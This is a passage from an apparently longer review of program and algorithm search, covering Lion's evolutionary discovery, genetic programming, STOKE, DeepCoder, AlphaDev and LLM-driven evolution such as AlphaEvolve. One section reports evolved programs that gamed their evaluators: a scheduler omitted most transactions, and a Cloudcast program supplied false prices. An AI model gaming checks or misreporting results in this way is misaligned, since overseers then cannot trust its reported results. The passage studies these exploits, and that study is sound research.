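The comparison with random search shows only that random search would need more than four times evolution's budget to match it. The comparison is also uneven, because evolution started from AdamW and so was ahead of random search before its first mutation. The other baseline also started from AdamW, so it is better evidence for evolution. Tuning the constants with four times the budget achieved less than changing the structure.

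Starting Lion's search from AdamW was a practical necessity because testing one program took up to 20 minutes on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed training because the rest duplicated earlier ones. Including repeat searches and a second round that started from the best program found so far, the whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. Without a starting design, AutoML-Zero's evolution needed 43 million tests to find an affine program. At 20 minutes each, that many tests would take more than 1,600 chip-years.

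### From the evolved program to Lion

The winning program contained several steps that did nothing useful, including an inverse sine and a hyperbolic cosine. Chen and colleagues removed these and simplified the rest by hand. The result was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". With gradient g, weight w, learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step computes

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

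m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

The sign function gives +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same distance. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which saves memory.

Lion's descent from AdamW is easy to see in the evolved code. Where AdamW divides m by √v, the evolved program divided a variable by the square root of its own square, which is the same as taking its sign. The last lines, which apply weight decay and the learning rate, matched AdamW's except for their constants.

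The running average was harder to recognise. With its constants rounded, the evolved program first computed a = 0.1g + 0.9v and then replaced v with 1.1a − 0.1g. Substituting the first formula into the second gives 0.01g + 0.99v, which is an ordinary running average with a long memory.

Human researchers had already designed optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient. Lion also uses one average for the update and a slower one for the memory, a new detail that blind mutation found. A small image classifier reached 79.5% accuracy when trained with Lion and 78.9% with AdamW, but only 78.2% with a version of Lion that used a single average.

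### Filters for selecting a useful program

Random mutation produces so many programs with errors that early versions of the search made no progress. Chen and colleagues added a check that works out the type and shape of every variable before a program runs. If the program is invalid, the search mutates the parent again until it gets a valid child.

A second filter removed programs that did well only on small tasks. The real training tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than those used in the search, and programs often kept improving on the search tasks while getting worse on larger ones. In half of 50 runs, this began early in the search. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the search tasks, then tested only those that beat the baseline on one a hundred times larger. Selecting programs on the small tasks alone could easily have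 produced a worse optimiser.

Human knowledge therefore entered through the starting program, the supplied gradient, the choice of functions, both filters and the final simplification. Chen and colleagues note that their search space favours algorithms similar to existing ones and lacks the functions needed for advanced second-order methods, which also use information about how the gradient changes.

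### How useful Lion turned out to be

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Lion's gain depended heavily on the task. It raised one image classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, but the gain was only 0.65 points on the same network with stronger data augmentation, and 0.1 points on an older type of image network. Lion cut the compute for some image pre-training by up to a factor of five, but it did not improve perplexity when they trained language models of up to 7.5 billion weights on a large data set.

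Later results on language models are also mixed. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes a test on a model with 355 million weights in which AdamW did slightly better than Lion. The developers of Sophia, a rival optimiser, ran that test, and the paper warns that researchers may tune their own optimiser better than the others. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), many newer optimisers beat AdamW in short runs, and Lion benefited from larger batches, as Chen and colleagues had found. Lion is an improvement in some settings, but the evidence doesn't support a general speed-up.

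### Language models as the source of mutations

Newer projects keep the evolutionary loop but use a language model to write the mutations. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) argues that these mutations are learned proposals rather than blind changes, so the method is a form of directed search. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the search starts from standard algorithms for learning to play games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro edits the code of a successful candidate, and the system scores the new version on a set of small games.

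A language model may simply reproduce published algorithms from its training data. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) therefore prompts the model to redesign one mechanism in response to measured weaknesses and errors, and forbids it to copy any known update rule. The ban makes new ideas more likely, but it excludes the candidates most likely to work.

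*CliffSearch* (2026) applies the approach to Lion's problem. Its language-model agents start from Adam, its successor AdamW and Muon, a newer human design. Each run has a population of eight and lasts three generations, so it tests only a few dozen optimisers if each generation replaces the whole population. The best new optimiser in each of four runs was a variant of Muon. Two runs with one agent configuration ended with losses of 1.77 and 1.78, and two with another ended at 2.87 and 3.76, so the results may depend strongly on how people set up the agents.

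A search of a few dozen candidates is tiny compared with the tens of thousands that Chen and colleagues trained, but a good final score doesn't show how much of that reduction comes from the language model. Blind mutation would also benefit from starting with Muon, which is a much better starting point than an empty program. To isolate the language model's contribution, researchers would have to replace its edits with random ones and keep the starting programs, filters and number of training runs the same.

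## Program synthesis: genetic programming, guided enumeration and language models

Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that meets a specification, which may be a description in words, an existing program that needs a faster equivalent, or a set of example inputs with their correct outputs. AutoML-Zero and the search behind Lion also looked for programs, but those programs were learning algorithms, and one learning algorithm can be slightly better than another. In program synthesis, nearly every candidate is wrong, so blind local search can make progress only if some wrong programs score better than others.

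### How the number of programs grows

Suppose a small language has 30 operations and each line of a program applies one of them. A five-line program then has 30^5, or 24.3 million, possible sequences of operations. Each operation also takes two values, chosen from the program's one input and the results of earlier lines, so there is one choice of values on the first line, four on the second and 25 on the fifth. This multiplies the count by 14,400, to about 350 billion programs. With ten lines there are about 8 × 10^27.

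In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) wrote a search program for a similar language. It tests about three million programs per second, so trying all the five-line programs would take 32 hours and trying all the ten-line ones about 80 trillion years.

Knowing which operations a program needs narrows the search more as programs get longer. Ruling out all but 10 of the 30 operations cuts the number of possible five-line programs by a factor of 243 and the number of ten-line programs by a factor of 59,049.

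### Genetic programming

Genetic programming is evolutionary search applied to programs. It starts from a population of random programs and scores each one on the examples.

Most random edits break a working program. Schulte, Fry and Fast (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to 22 programs and found that just over 30% of the changes did not affect the programs' test results. If edits were independent, five in a row would leave the test results unchanged about once in 400 times. Genetic programming therefore has to produce many variants and discard most of them.

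*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) compared genetic programming with random search and two learned methods. The programs were 100 characters long in BF, a language with eight commands, so there were about 10^90 possible programs. Each method made 25 attempts at each of 26 tasks, such as reversing a list, and could run up to 20 million programs per attempt.

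In both learned methods, a small neural network writes programs one character at a time. Policy gradient, the reinforcement learning method that Zoph and Le used to search for architectures, makes the network more likely to write programs that score well. Priority queue training repeatedly trains the network to imitate the ten best programs found so far. Both networks start with random weights, so they learn only from their own search.

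| Method | Attempts that solved the search examples | Attempts that also solved new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10% | 4% |
| Policy gradient | 13% | 6% |
| Genetic programming | 34% | 17% |
| Priority queue training | 52% | 23% |

Priority queue training was more reliable than genetic programming but did not solve a wider range of tasks. It found a program that fit the search examples at least once on 17 tasks, compared with 18 for genetic programming. More than half of its programs that fit those examples failed on new ones, often because they worked only for inputs like those in the search.

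Random search could succeed in such a large space because many characters in a BF program have no effect, so a vast number of programs do the same thing. On one task, random search found a program that fit the search examples in all 25 attempts.

All the methods in this experiment used graded scores, which measured how far each output was from the correct output. Without graded scores, the tasks would have resembled the Needle problem.

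The benefit of selection varies greatly between tasks. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes a synthesiser called MAKESPEARE, which moves through programs that get progressively more examples right. On its smallest problem, which needs five instructions, trying programs in random order took about 400 million tests, over 1,000 times as many as MAKESPEARE. But *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (2019) cites a project on automatic software repair in which random search did better than genetic programming in 23 of 24 cases. One plausible reason is that a patch usually either fixes a bug or doesn't, so there are few partial successes to select.

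### STOKE: blind edits with partial credit

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and applies known rules to make them faster. A superoptimiser searches for the fastest sequence of instructions that does the same job. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a superoptimiser that searches by making random edits. Each edit replaces an instruction, changes an operation or one of its inputs, or swaps two instructions.

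STOKE scores each candidate by combining a measure of its errors with an estimate of its running time, and lower is better. It always accepts an edit that lowers the score. If an edit raises the score by Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability exp(−0.1Δ), which is 37% when Δ is 10. Accepting some harmful edits helps the search escape from programs that no single edit can improve.

To measure errors, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs by default and counts the wrong bits in the output. It can run nearly 500,000 tests per second, but it could check fewer than 100 candidates per second by formally proving that two programs are equivalent. It therefore attempts a proof only when a candidate passes every test.

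Schkufza and colleagues' original cost function counted the wrong bits in each register (a storage slot in the processor). If the answer should be 1111 in one register, a candidate that left 0000 there but put 1111 in another register was treated as completely wrong. They changed the function to give credit for a right value in the wrong place, minus a small penalty. With this change, the search found a correct program for Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in cryptography. In the same time, the original version did only slightly better than pure random search. Both versions made equally blind edits, so the whole improvement came from human knowledge about what counts as progress.

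The final program for this routine had 11 instructions, 16 fewer than the output of the compiler gcc at its highest optimisation setting, and ran 1.6 times as fast. It was also slightly faster than experts' handwritten code. STOKE had 30 minutes to find correct programs and another 30 to speed them up, on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. An earlier version, which started from the compiler's unoptimised code, usually matched gcc but rarely matched the experts. Their algorithm was too different from the unoptimised code to reach through small improvements, but STOKE could reach it by starting from random instructions.

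On most of the other test routines, STOKE matched or beat gcc, but it could not handle loops. It also failed to build three routines from scratch, including one that rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit and gets an excellent score, even though it contains nothing the search can build on.

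### Learned search against blind edits

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) compared a blind search like STOKE's with Google DeepMind's AlphaDev. AlphaDev builds a program one instruction at a time, using a neural network to predict which instructions are promising and how good the finished program will be. Both systems had to write very short routines that sort three to five numbers, and the blind search had at least as much time and computing power as AlphaDev.

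Starting from nothing, the blind search failed to find the shortest programs for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers. For routines that accept lists of different lengths, which need branches (if–else decisions), it found no correct program. It tested up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million, about 2.6 million times fewer. But AlphaDev used far more computation on each program, so its advantage in compute was much smaller than that ratio. The experiment can't measure that advantage because the blind search never reached the target.

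When the blind search instead started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the routines without branches and used less compute, but AlphaDev's programs were still faster on the routines with branches. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) reports a simple hand-written routine for sorting three numbers that ran about 4% faster than AlphaDev's in one benchmark.

### DeepCoder: choosing which operations to try first

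Enumeration tries programs in a systematic order rather than at random. Balog and colleagues used a neural network to decide which operations the search should try first. Their language has 34 building blocks for handling lists of numbers, such as "sort", "reverse" and "multiply by 4".

Examples often reveal part of the program. If the outputs are all negative, all divisible by 4 and in decreasing order, the program probably filters, multiplies and sorts. The researchers generated random programs, ran them to get examples, and trained the network to predict from five examples which building blocks a program contains. The search then tries the most probable building blocks first. If the prediction is wrong, the search takes longer but can still find the program.

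The table gives the time depth-first search takes to solve a given share of the test problems. This search tries every continuation of one opening line before moving on to the next. The figures for five-line programs are as reproduced in *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (Zohar and Wolf, 2018).

| Program length | Problems solved | Without the network | With the network | Speed-up |
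|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lines | 20% | 41 ms | 2.7 ms | 15.2 |
| 3 lines | 40% | 126 ms | 33 ms | 3.9 |
| 3 lines | 60% | 314 ms | 110 ms | 2.9 |
| 5 lines | 20% | 163 s | 24 s | 6.8 |
| 5 lines | 40% | 2,887 s | 514 s | 5.6 |
| 5 lines | 60% | 6,832 s | 2,654 s | 2.6 |

The search without the network still had some guidance, because it tried the most common building blocks overall first. The speed-ups fall as the share of solved problems rises, probably because the harder problems include those where the network's predictions were poor.

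The speed-ups did not grow consistently with program length, although good predictions should help more in a larger search space. One reason is that the network predicts whether a building block occurs anywhere in the program, while depth-first search depends on which one comes first, and a wrong first line wastes a great deal of time. Another method searches with only the most probable building blocks and adds more if the search fails. The network made that method 31 to 62 times faster on three-line programs.

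Zohar and Wolf made the guidance more specific. After each line, their network uses the values the program has computed so far to predict the whole next line. They compared it with their own version of DeepCoder, allowing 5,000 seconds per problem.

| Program length | DeepCoder | Guidance at every line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lines | 63% | 99.6% |
| 8 lines | 11% | 91% |
| 10 lines | 7% | 74% |
| 14 lines | 2% | 60% |

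If a model makes only one prediction for the whole program, the search still grows exponentially with program length. Updating the prediction after each line keeps the number of plausible continuations small, so guidance helps more as programs get longer, provided it is accurate enough.

Poor guidance can be worse than none. *Narcissus* (2026) uses a language model to guide enumeration. With 300 seconds per problem, it solved 350 of 587 bit-manipulation problems, while unguided enumeration solved 300 and an earlier method with simpler, static guidance solved only 102. When each method was limited to a million programs and could not divide a problem into parts, guided enumeration solved 26 problems and unguided enumeration solved 27. Unguided enumeration is a strong baseline on short programs because it spends no time choosing which programs to try.

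### Language models against genetic programming

A language model can write a whole program at once, using what it learned from existing code. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) was the first paper to compare a language model with genetic programming on standard problems. It tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then based on OpenAI's Codex model, on two sets of introductory programming problems, PSB1 and PSB2.

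Copilot solved 24 of the 29 problems in PSB1, and the best-performing types of genetic programming solved 25. In PSB2, Copilot solved 15 of 25 and genetic programming solved 17. The totals are similar, but the budgets were very different. Copilot could make about ten suggestions per problem, which took seconds. The genetic programming results came from many papers, which usually ran each method 100 times and counted a problem as solved if one run succeeded. A single run could take days. On the six PSB2 problems that only genetic programming solved, fewer than 10% of its runs succeeded. The two also worked from different specifications, with Copilot receiving a description in words and genetic programming receiving examples.

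Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more even in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*. They ran PushGP, a leading genetic programming system, 100 times on each PSB2 problem, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 100 separate solutions. GPT-4o got no feedback, so these were independent samples. A solution had to pass 200 examples and 2,000 further tests. The last column gives the average over all 25 problems.

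| Method | Problems solved at least once | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, from examples | 17 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, from examples | 15 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, from a description | 13 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, from both | 18 | 54% |

Given the same information, PushGP and GPT-4o did about equally well. Giving GPT-4o a description of the task made a large difference. For example, one task was to find the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. PushGP solved this from examples in 75% of runs, and GPT-4o in only 9% of attempts. GPT-4o always succeeded when it had the description, which practically states the algorithm.

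However, an "attempt" is very different for each method. GPT-4o writes one program, while a PushGP run can test 1.2 million, with a population of 1,000 over up to 1,200 generations. On the Basement problem, one PushGP run in 100 succeeded, or up to 120 million programs per success, while GPT-4o solved it every time from the description. Even from examples alone, GPT-4o needed about one program per success on the well-known Fizz Buzz problem, compared with up to 1.5 million for PushGP.

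PushGP solved five problems that GPT-4o failed to solve in any condition. The clearest case was Snow Day, which PushGP solved in 12% of runs, or about once per 10 million programs. But GPT-4o could plausibly fail 100 times in a row with a true success rate of 1% or 2%, so it might still have needed far fewer programs than PushGP. More recent language models are also much better at programming than GPT-4o, so these results understate what informed proposals can now achieve.

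### The cost of training

Counting only the programs that each method tries leaves out the language model's training. Hernandez and colleagues point out that Codex learned from 159 gigabytes of code in 54 million public repositories, and they cite an estimate that training GPT-3, the model Codex was built on, cost $4.3 million. They recommend giving genetic programming the same total compute as the language model, including the compute used for training, but leave that experiment for future work.

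How much this matters depends on how often people use the model. $4.3 million is $172,000 per problem if spread over the 25 problems in PSB2, but only 43 cents per problem if spread over ten million. Genetic programming has to start again for each new problem, while a trained model can reuse what it has learned. The dollar figure also omits the decades of work by the programmers who wrote the code the model was trained on, which accounts for part of the model's advantage over blind search.

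Some of that knowledge may be of the answers themselves, because many PSB2 problems come from programming websites. When Sobania and colleagues typed the first five words of one problem, Copilot completed a similar description and wrote a function for it. But when they changed several details of another problem, Copilot implemented all the changes correctly, so it was not just repeating a stored solution. Still, success on familiar problems is weak evidence of how well a model would do on problems that nobody has solved.

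### When knowledge matters more than feedback

A calculation shows how knowledge and graded feedback can substitute for each other. Suppose a program has ten lines, and only one of 30 possible operations is right for each line. In the second row of the table, each attempt changes one random line to a random operation, and the score is the number of right lines. In the other rows, each attempt is independent, and the score shows only whether the whole program works.

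| Method | Average number of programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 590 trillion |
| Blind edits with credit for each right line | 880 |
| Informed proposals, 50% right per line | 1,024 |
| Informed proposals, 80% right per line | 9 |

Without partial credit, knowledge that gets each line right half the time improves the odds per attempt by a factor of more than 500 billion. If each correct line earns credit, blind edits do slightly better than those informed proposals. Informed proposals therefore improve the odds by orders of magnitude when the score doesn't improve until many parts are right at once. Blind edits can keep up when tests take little compute and each correct part improves the score, as on most of STOKE's routines.

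Real scores seldom give such clean credit, and a language model's accuracy per line depends on how closely the problem resembles its training data. Evolutionary loops built around a language model combine the two sources of information. In *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models‑Generated Code* (2025), Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues asked four language models to solve the PSB2 problems, then used evolutionary search with a graded score to repair the programs. Evolution significantly improved 50% to 75% of the solutions that were not already fully correct, depending on the model. It worked only when the model's program was already a sound basis for a correct one.

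## Evolving programs with language models, and the test against independent sampling

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to improve programs over many rounds, and both have found new mathematical results. A good result doesn't show how much the rounds helped, because the same model might have written an equally good program if asked enough times. The obvious control is to sample programs independently with the same budget and keep the best one.

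Every independent sample already draws on the model's knowledge, so independent sampling isn't blind search. Comparing it with evolution measures only what the evolutionary loop adds to that knowledge. A small gain from the loop wouldn't show that directed search has only a small advantage over blind search.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a task description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The system puts programs from a database in a prompt, and a language model replies with modified code. The evaluator scores the new programs, and only the best of the correct ones enter the database for use in later prompts.

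If every prompt used the top-scoring program, the search could get stuck on variations of it. AlphaEvolve therefore uses two techniques from evolutionary computing to keep the database varied. It can divide the programs into islands, populations that evolve separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind, even when other kinds score higher.

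*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations, although these are informed rather than blind.

FunSearch, the earlier system, evolves short pieces of code. According to *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), it already used islands (separately evolving populations), chose parents by score, and showed the model several earlier solutions at once to combine. It also needed a very large number of attempts. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) puts one of its mathematical searches at two million programs and $800 to $1,400 in computing costs.

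AlphaEvolve can edit whole codebases. Smith reports that it matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%. One of these records was the first improvement in 56 years on a classic method for multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve has also improved practical code in data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler output (*Towards Scientific Intelligence*, 2025). Improvements over existing code show that the system is useful, but not how much of the gain comes from the evolutionary loop and how much from the language model.

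People also contribute a lot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 of language-model use on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they tested ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system designed to need few attempts. It ran for 500 to 800 generations per problem, producing one new program per generation.

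They compared it with two simple baselines. The first was independent sampling of up to 2,000 programs. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs, is shown three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully, with their scores, and then writes 20 more. The process restarts after ten rounds. The model sees scores during the search, but the method uses them to select programs only when choosing the best one at the end.

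| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
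| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The sequential baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, this suggests that it and the sequential baseline are about equally good, not that the simpler method is better. The outcome also depends on the setup. In an earlier workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported that independent sampling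 matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems.

None of the $20 methods came close to AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, so its lead there could come from the budget, expert guidance or the loop.

Independent sampling may do well on these problems because much of the search can happen inside each sampled program, without an outer loop. To pack circles, for example, the model can write a program that tries many arrangements and improves them numerically. Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes. Beck and colleagues found that raising a program's time limit from 5 to 20 seconds could improve results considerably.

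Feedback was more useful in machine learning competitions. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours on each of ten Kaggle contests and compared the baselines with AIDE, a code-evolution system built for such contests. New programs almost always produced errors, so the researchers had to let both baselines debug their code. AIDE and the sequential baseline each beat the median human entry in eight contests, and independent sampling did so in four. Seeing earlier programs that worked evidently helped, but there was no clear benefit from also using scores to choose between them, as AIDE did.

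### A better problem beat a better search

One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, also shows how much results depend on the search space. It concerns how tightly a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, can both be confined. The aim is to find a function that gives the lowest possible bound. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 using the first four terms of a series. AlphaEvolve searched the same family of functions and reached 0.3521, and all three methods in Gideoni and colleagues' test also stopped there.

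Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them instead of four. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. The largest gain came from a choice people made before the search began, as in architecture search, where experts built the search spaces.

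Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. The circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Independent sampling reached 2.632 with a minimal prompt. When the prompt included a function that computes the best radii for any given set of centres, it reached 2.63598 within 1,000 samples, matching ShinkaEvolve. A hint can also do harm. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs from an uninformative starting program, but in only one of three from a program that placed the circles in rings.

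These results support Gideoni and colleagues' view that the design of the search space matters more than the search method, at least on these problems. But they reformulated only one problem, and they chose one where every method had already reached the same limit. A better search method has more room to help on problems where the methods still give different answers.

### One run or forty

Most papers on evolutionary loops report one to three runs per method. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough. They ran three systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, all with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The systems were OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and two newer designs, EvoX and AdaEvolve.

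The ranking of the systems changed with the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, the results were:

| System | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |

A consistent system does well in a single run, but a system whose results vary more can overtake it when only the best of 40 runs counts. The reversal looked larger on Cloudcast, a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions, where EvoX went from last to first. A later audit found that EvoX's top-scoring program on that task had misreported its costs, so part of that reversal may not be real.

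The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task of scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A comparison that fixes the number and length of runs in advance can therefore favour one system by accident. Gideoni and colleagues' single ShinkaEvolve runs may also understate what the system could do with $20, since several shorter runs might have worked better on some problems.

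### Equal numbers of tokens

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, an October 2026 follow-up by Oved, Pony and colleagues, compared the same three systems with independent sampling. Earlier comparisons had usually given both methods the same number of programs. But the prompt for an evolved program contains the current program and part of the database, which both grow during a run, while the prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description.

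Oved and colleagues found that one evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. The ratio was 4.6 on circle packing, 7.2 on transaction scheduling and 5.7 on average. With an equal token budget, sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts. Tokens per evolved program also differed between systems by a factor of up to 1.9 on the same task.

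They drew 8,000 independent samples per task and compared the best scores at equal token cost, after removing programs that cheated. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. They later repeated parts of the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's, as a range over the three systems.

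| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

The Gemini results weaken the general conclusion. On the three practical tasks, evolution's average advantage was 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini. Oved and colleagues first attributed the size of the advantage to the task, but they acknowledge that it also depends on the model.

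They also emphasize tokens more than their results justify. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Matching tokens gave sampling six times as many samples, but this made little difference because sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of samples raised its best score by 0.00% on circle packing, 0.38% on PRISM and 1.37% on Heilbronn.

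Because that curve is so flat, sampling would need a much larger budget to match even a modest gain from evolution. If each further doubling of the budget added another 1.37% on Heilbronn, sampling would need 15 to 18 more doublings to catch up, or at least tens of thousands of times the budget. On circle packing it might never catch up, although the gap was at most 4%. That gap may not be small for this problem, since AlphaEvolve's record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%.

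The 8,000 samples used only about a fifth as many tokens as the evolutionary runs, so Oved and colleagues compared both methods at that smaller budget. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so its reported advantages are lower bounds on what a larger budget would show.

### When repeated improvement pays

Oved and colleagues suggest that evolution helps on Heilbronn because the problem has a long path of improvements, so editing a good program keeps raising its score. To see why the length of the path matters, suppose a good program needs several improvements, each of which raises the score, and the model has a 10% chance of making each one in a given attempt. An evolutionary loop can add them one at a time, in about ten attempts each. Independent sampling has to make them all in one attempt, but each attempt costs a sixth as much.

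| Improvements needed | Average cost of sampling | Average cost of the loop, in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 360 |

Sampling takes less compute than the loop when there are one or two improvements to make, but with six it takes nearly 3,000 times as much. Sampling compares better when the model is more knowledgeable. If the model makes each improvement half the time, sampling needs 64 attempts to get all six, while the loop takes as much compute as 72 attempts. A loop should therefore help most on problems that are hard for the model but give credit for partial progress.

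### Programs that won by skipping the work

An evolutionary loop optimizes whatever the evaluator measures, so it can exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In transaction scheduling, the goal is to order database operations so that they finish quickly. AdaEvolve's best scheduler scored 21,277, nearly five times the 4,386 scored by EvoX's best. The task had three sets of 100 transactions, but AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one transaction from each. The evaluator checked that the scheduled transactions were in a valid order, but not that all 100 were included.

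Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick in the September test, so a single run would have had a 5% chance of exposing the fault. OpenEvolve's best program used a milder version that left out about 45 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. This correction was far larger than any from counting tokens.

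Selection makes such faults worse, because a program that exploits one gets a high score and becomes the parent of others. In the worst run on this task, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit. On Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated a plan's cost from prices the program itself supplied, so a program could report false prices. The researchers found this only by comparing the program's data with the real network. Circle packing and Heilbronn had evaluators that checked the whole output, and the researchers found no exploits there.

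These faults make other results on the same tasks hard to interpret. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added written descriptions of strategy to existing evolutionary systems and reported an average improvement of 20.6% on four practical tasks. Two of those tasks were PRISM and transaction scheduling, so the figure depends on whether the evaluators rejected incomplete work. The figure also compares one loop with another, so it does not measure how much either gains over independent sampling.

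Even with a correct evaluator, a program can be selected because it scored well by chance. Gideoni and colleagues used automated methods to design procedures that answer competition mathematics questions through several calls to a small language model. They tested each procedure three times on 30 questions, which was too few to tell good procedures from lucky ones. On the next year's questions, the selected procedures' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, while a hand-written majority vote fell by about five and did best overall. When the researchers measured accuracy more carefully, ShinkaEvolve's procedure was no better than the one from independent sampling. When they tested the promising candidates on more questions before choosing, independent sampling improved enough to match the majority vote but not to beat it.

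### Does a scientific method help?

Smith built The Little Scientist to make the reasons for each change explicit, unlike the loops described so far. Before each change, its agent had to write down a hypothesis and a predicted score, and afterwards explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

The task was to write an algorithm that finds short recurring patterns in DNA where proteins attach. The agent's algorithm beat STREME, a standard tool. Its average score over 132 data sets was 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times faster. Smith then tested whether the method's hypotheses and predictions had caused the improvement.

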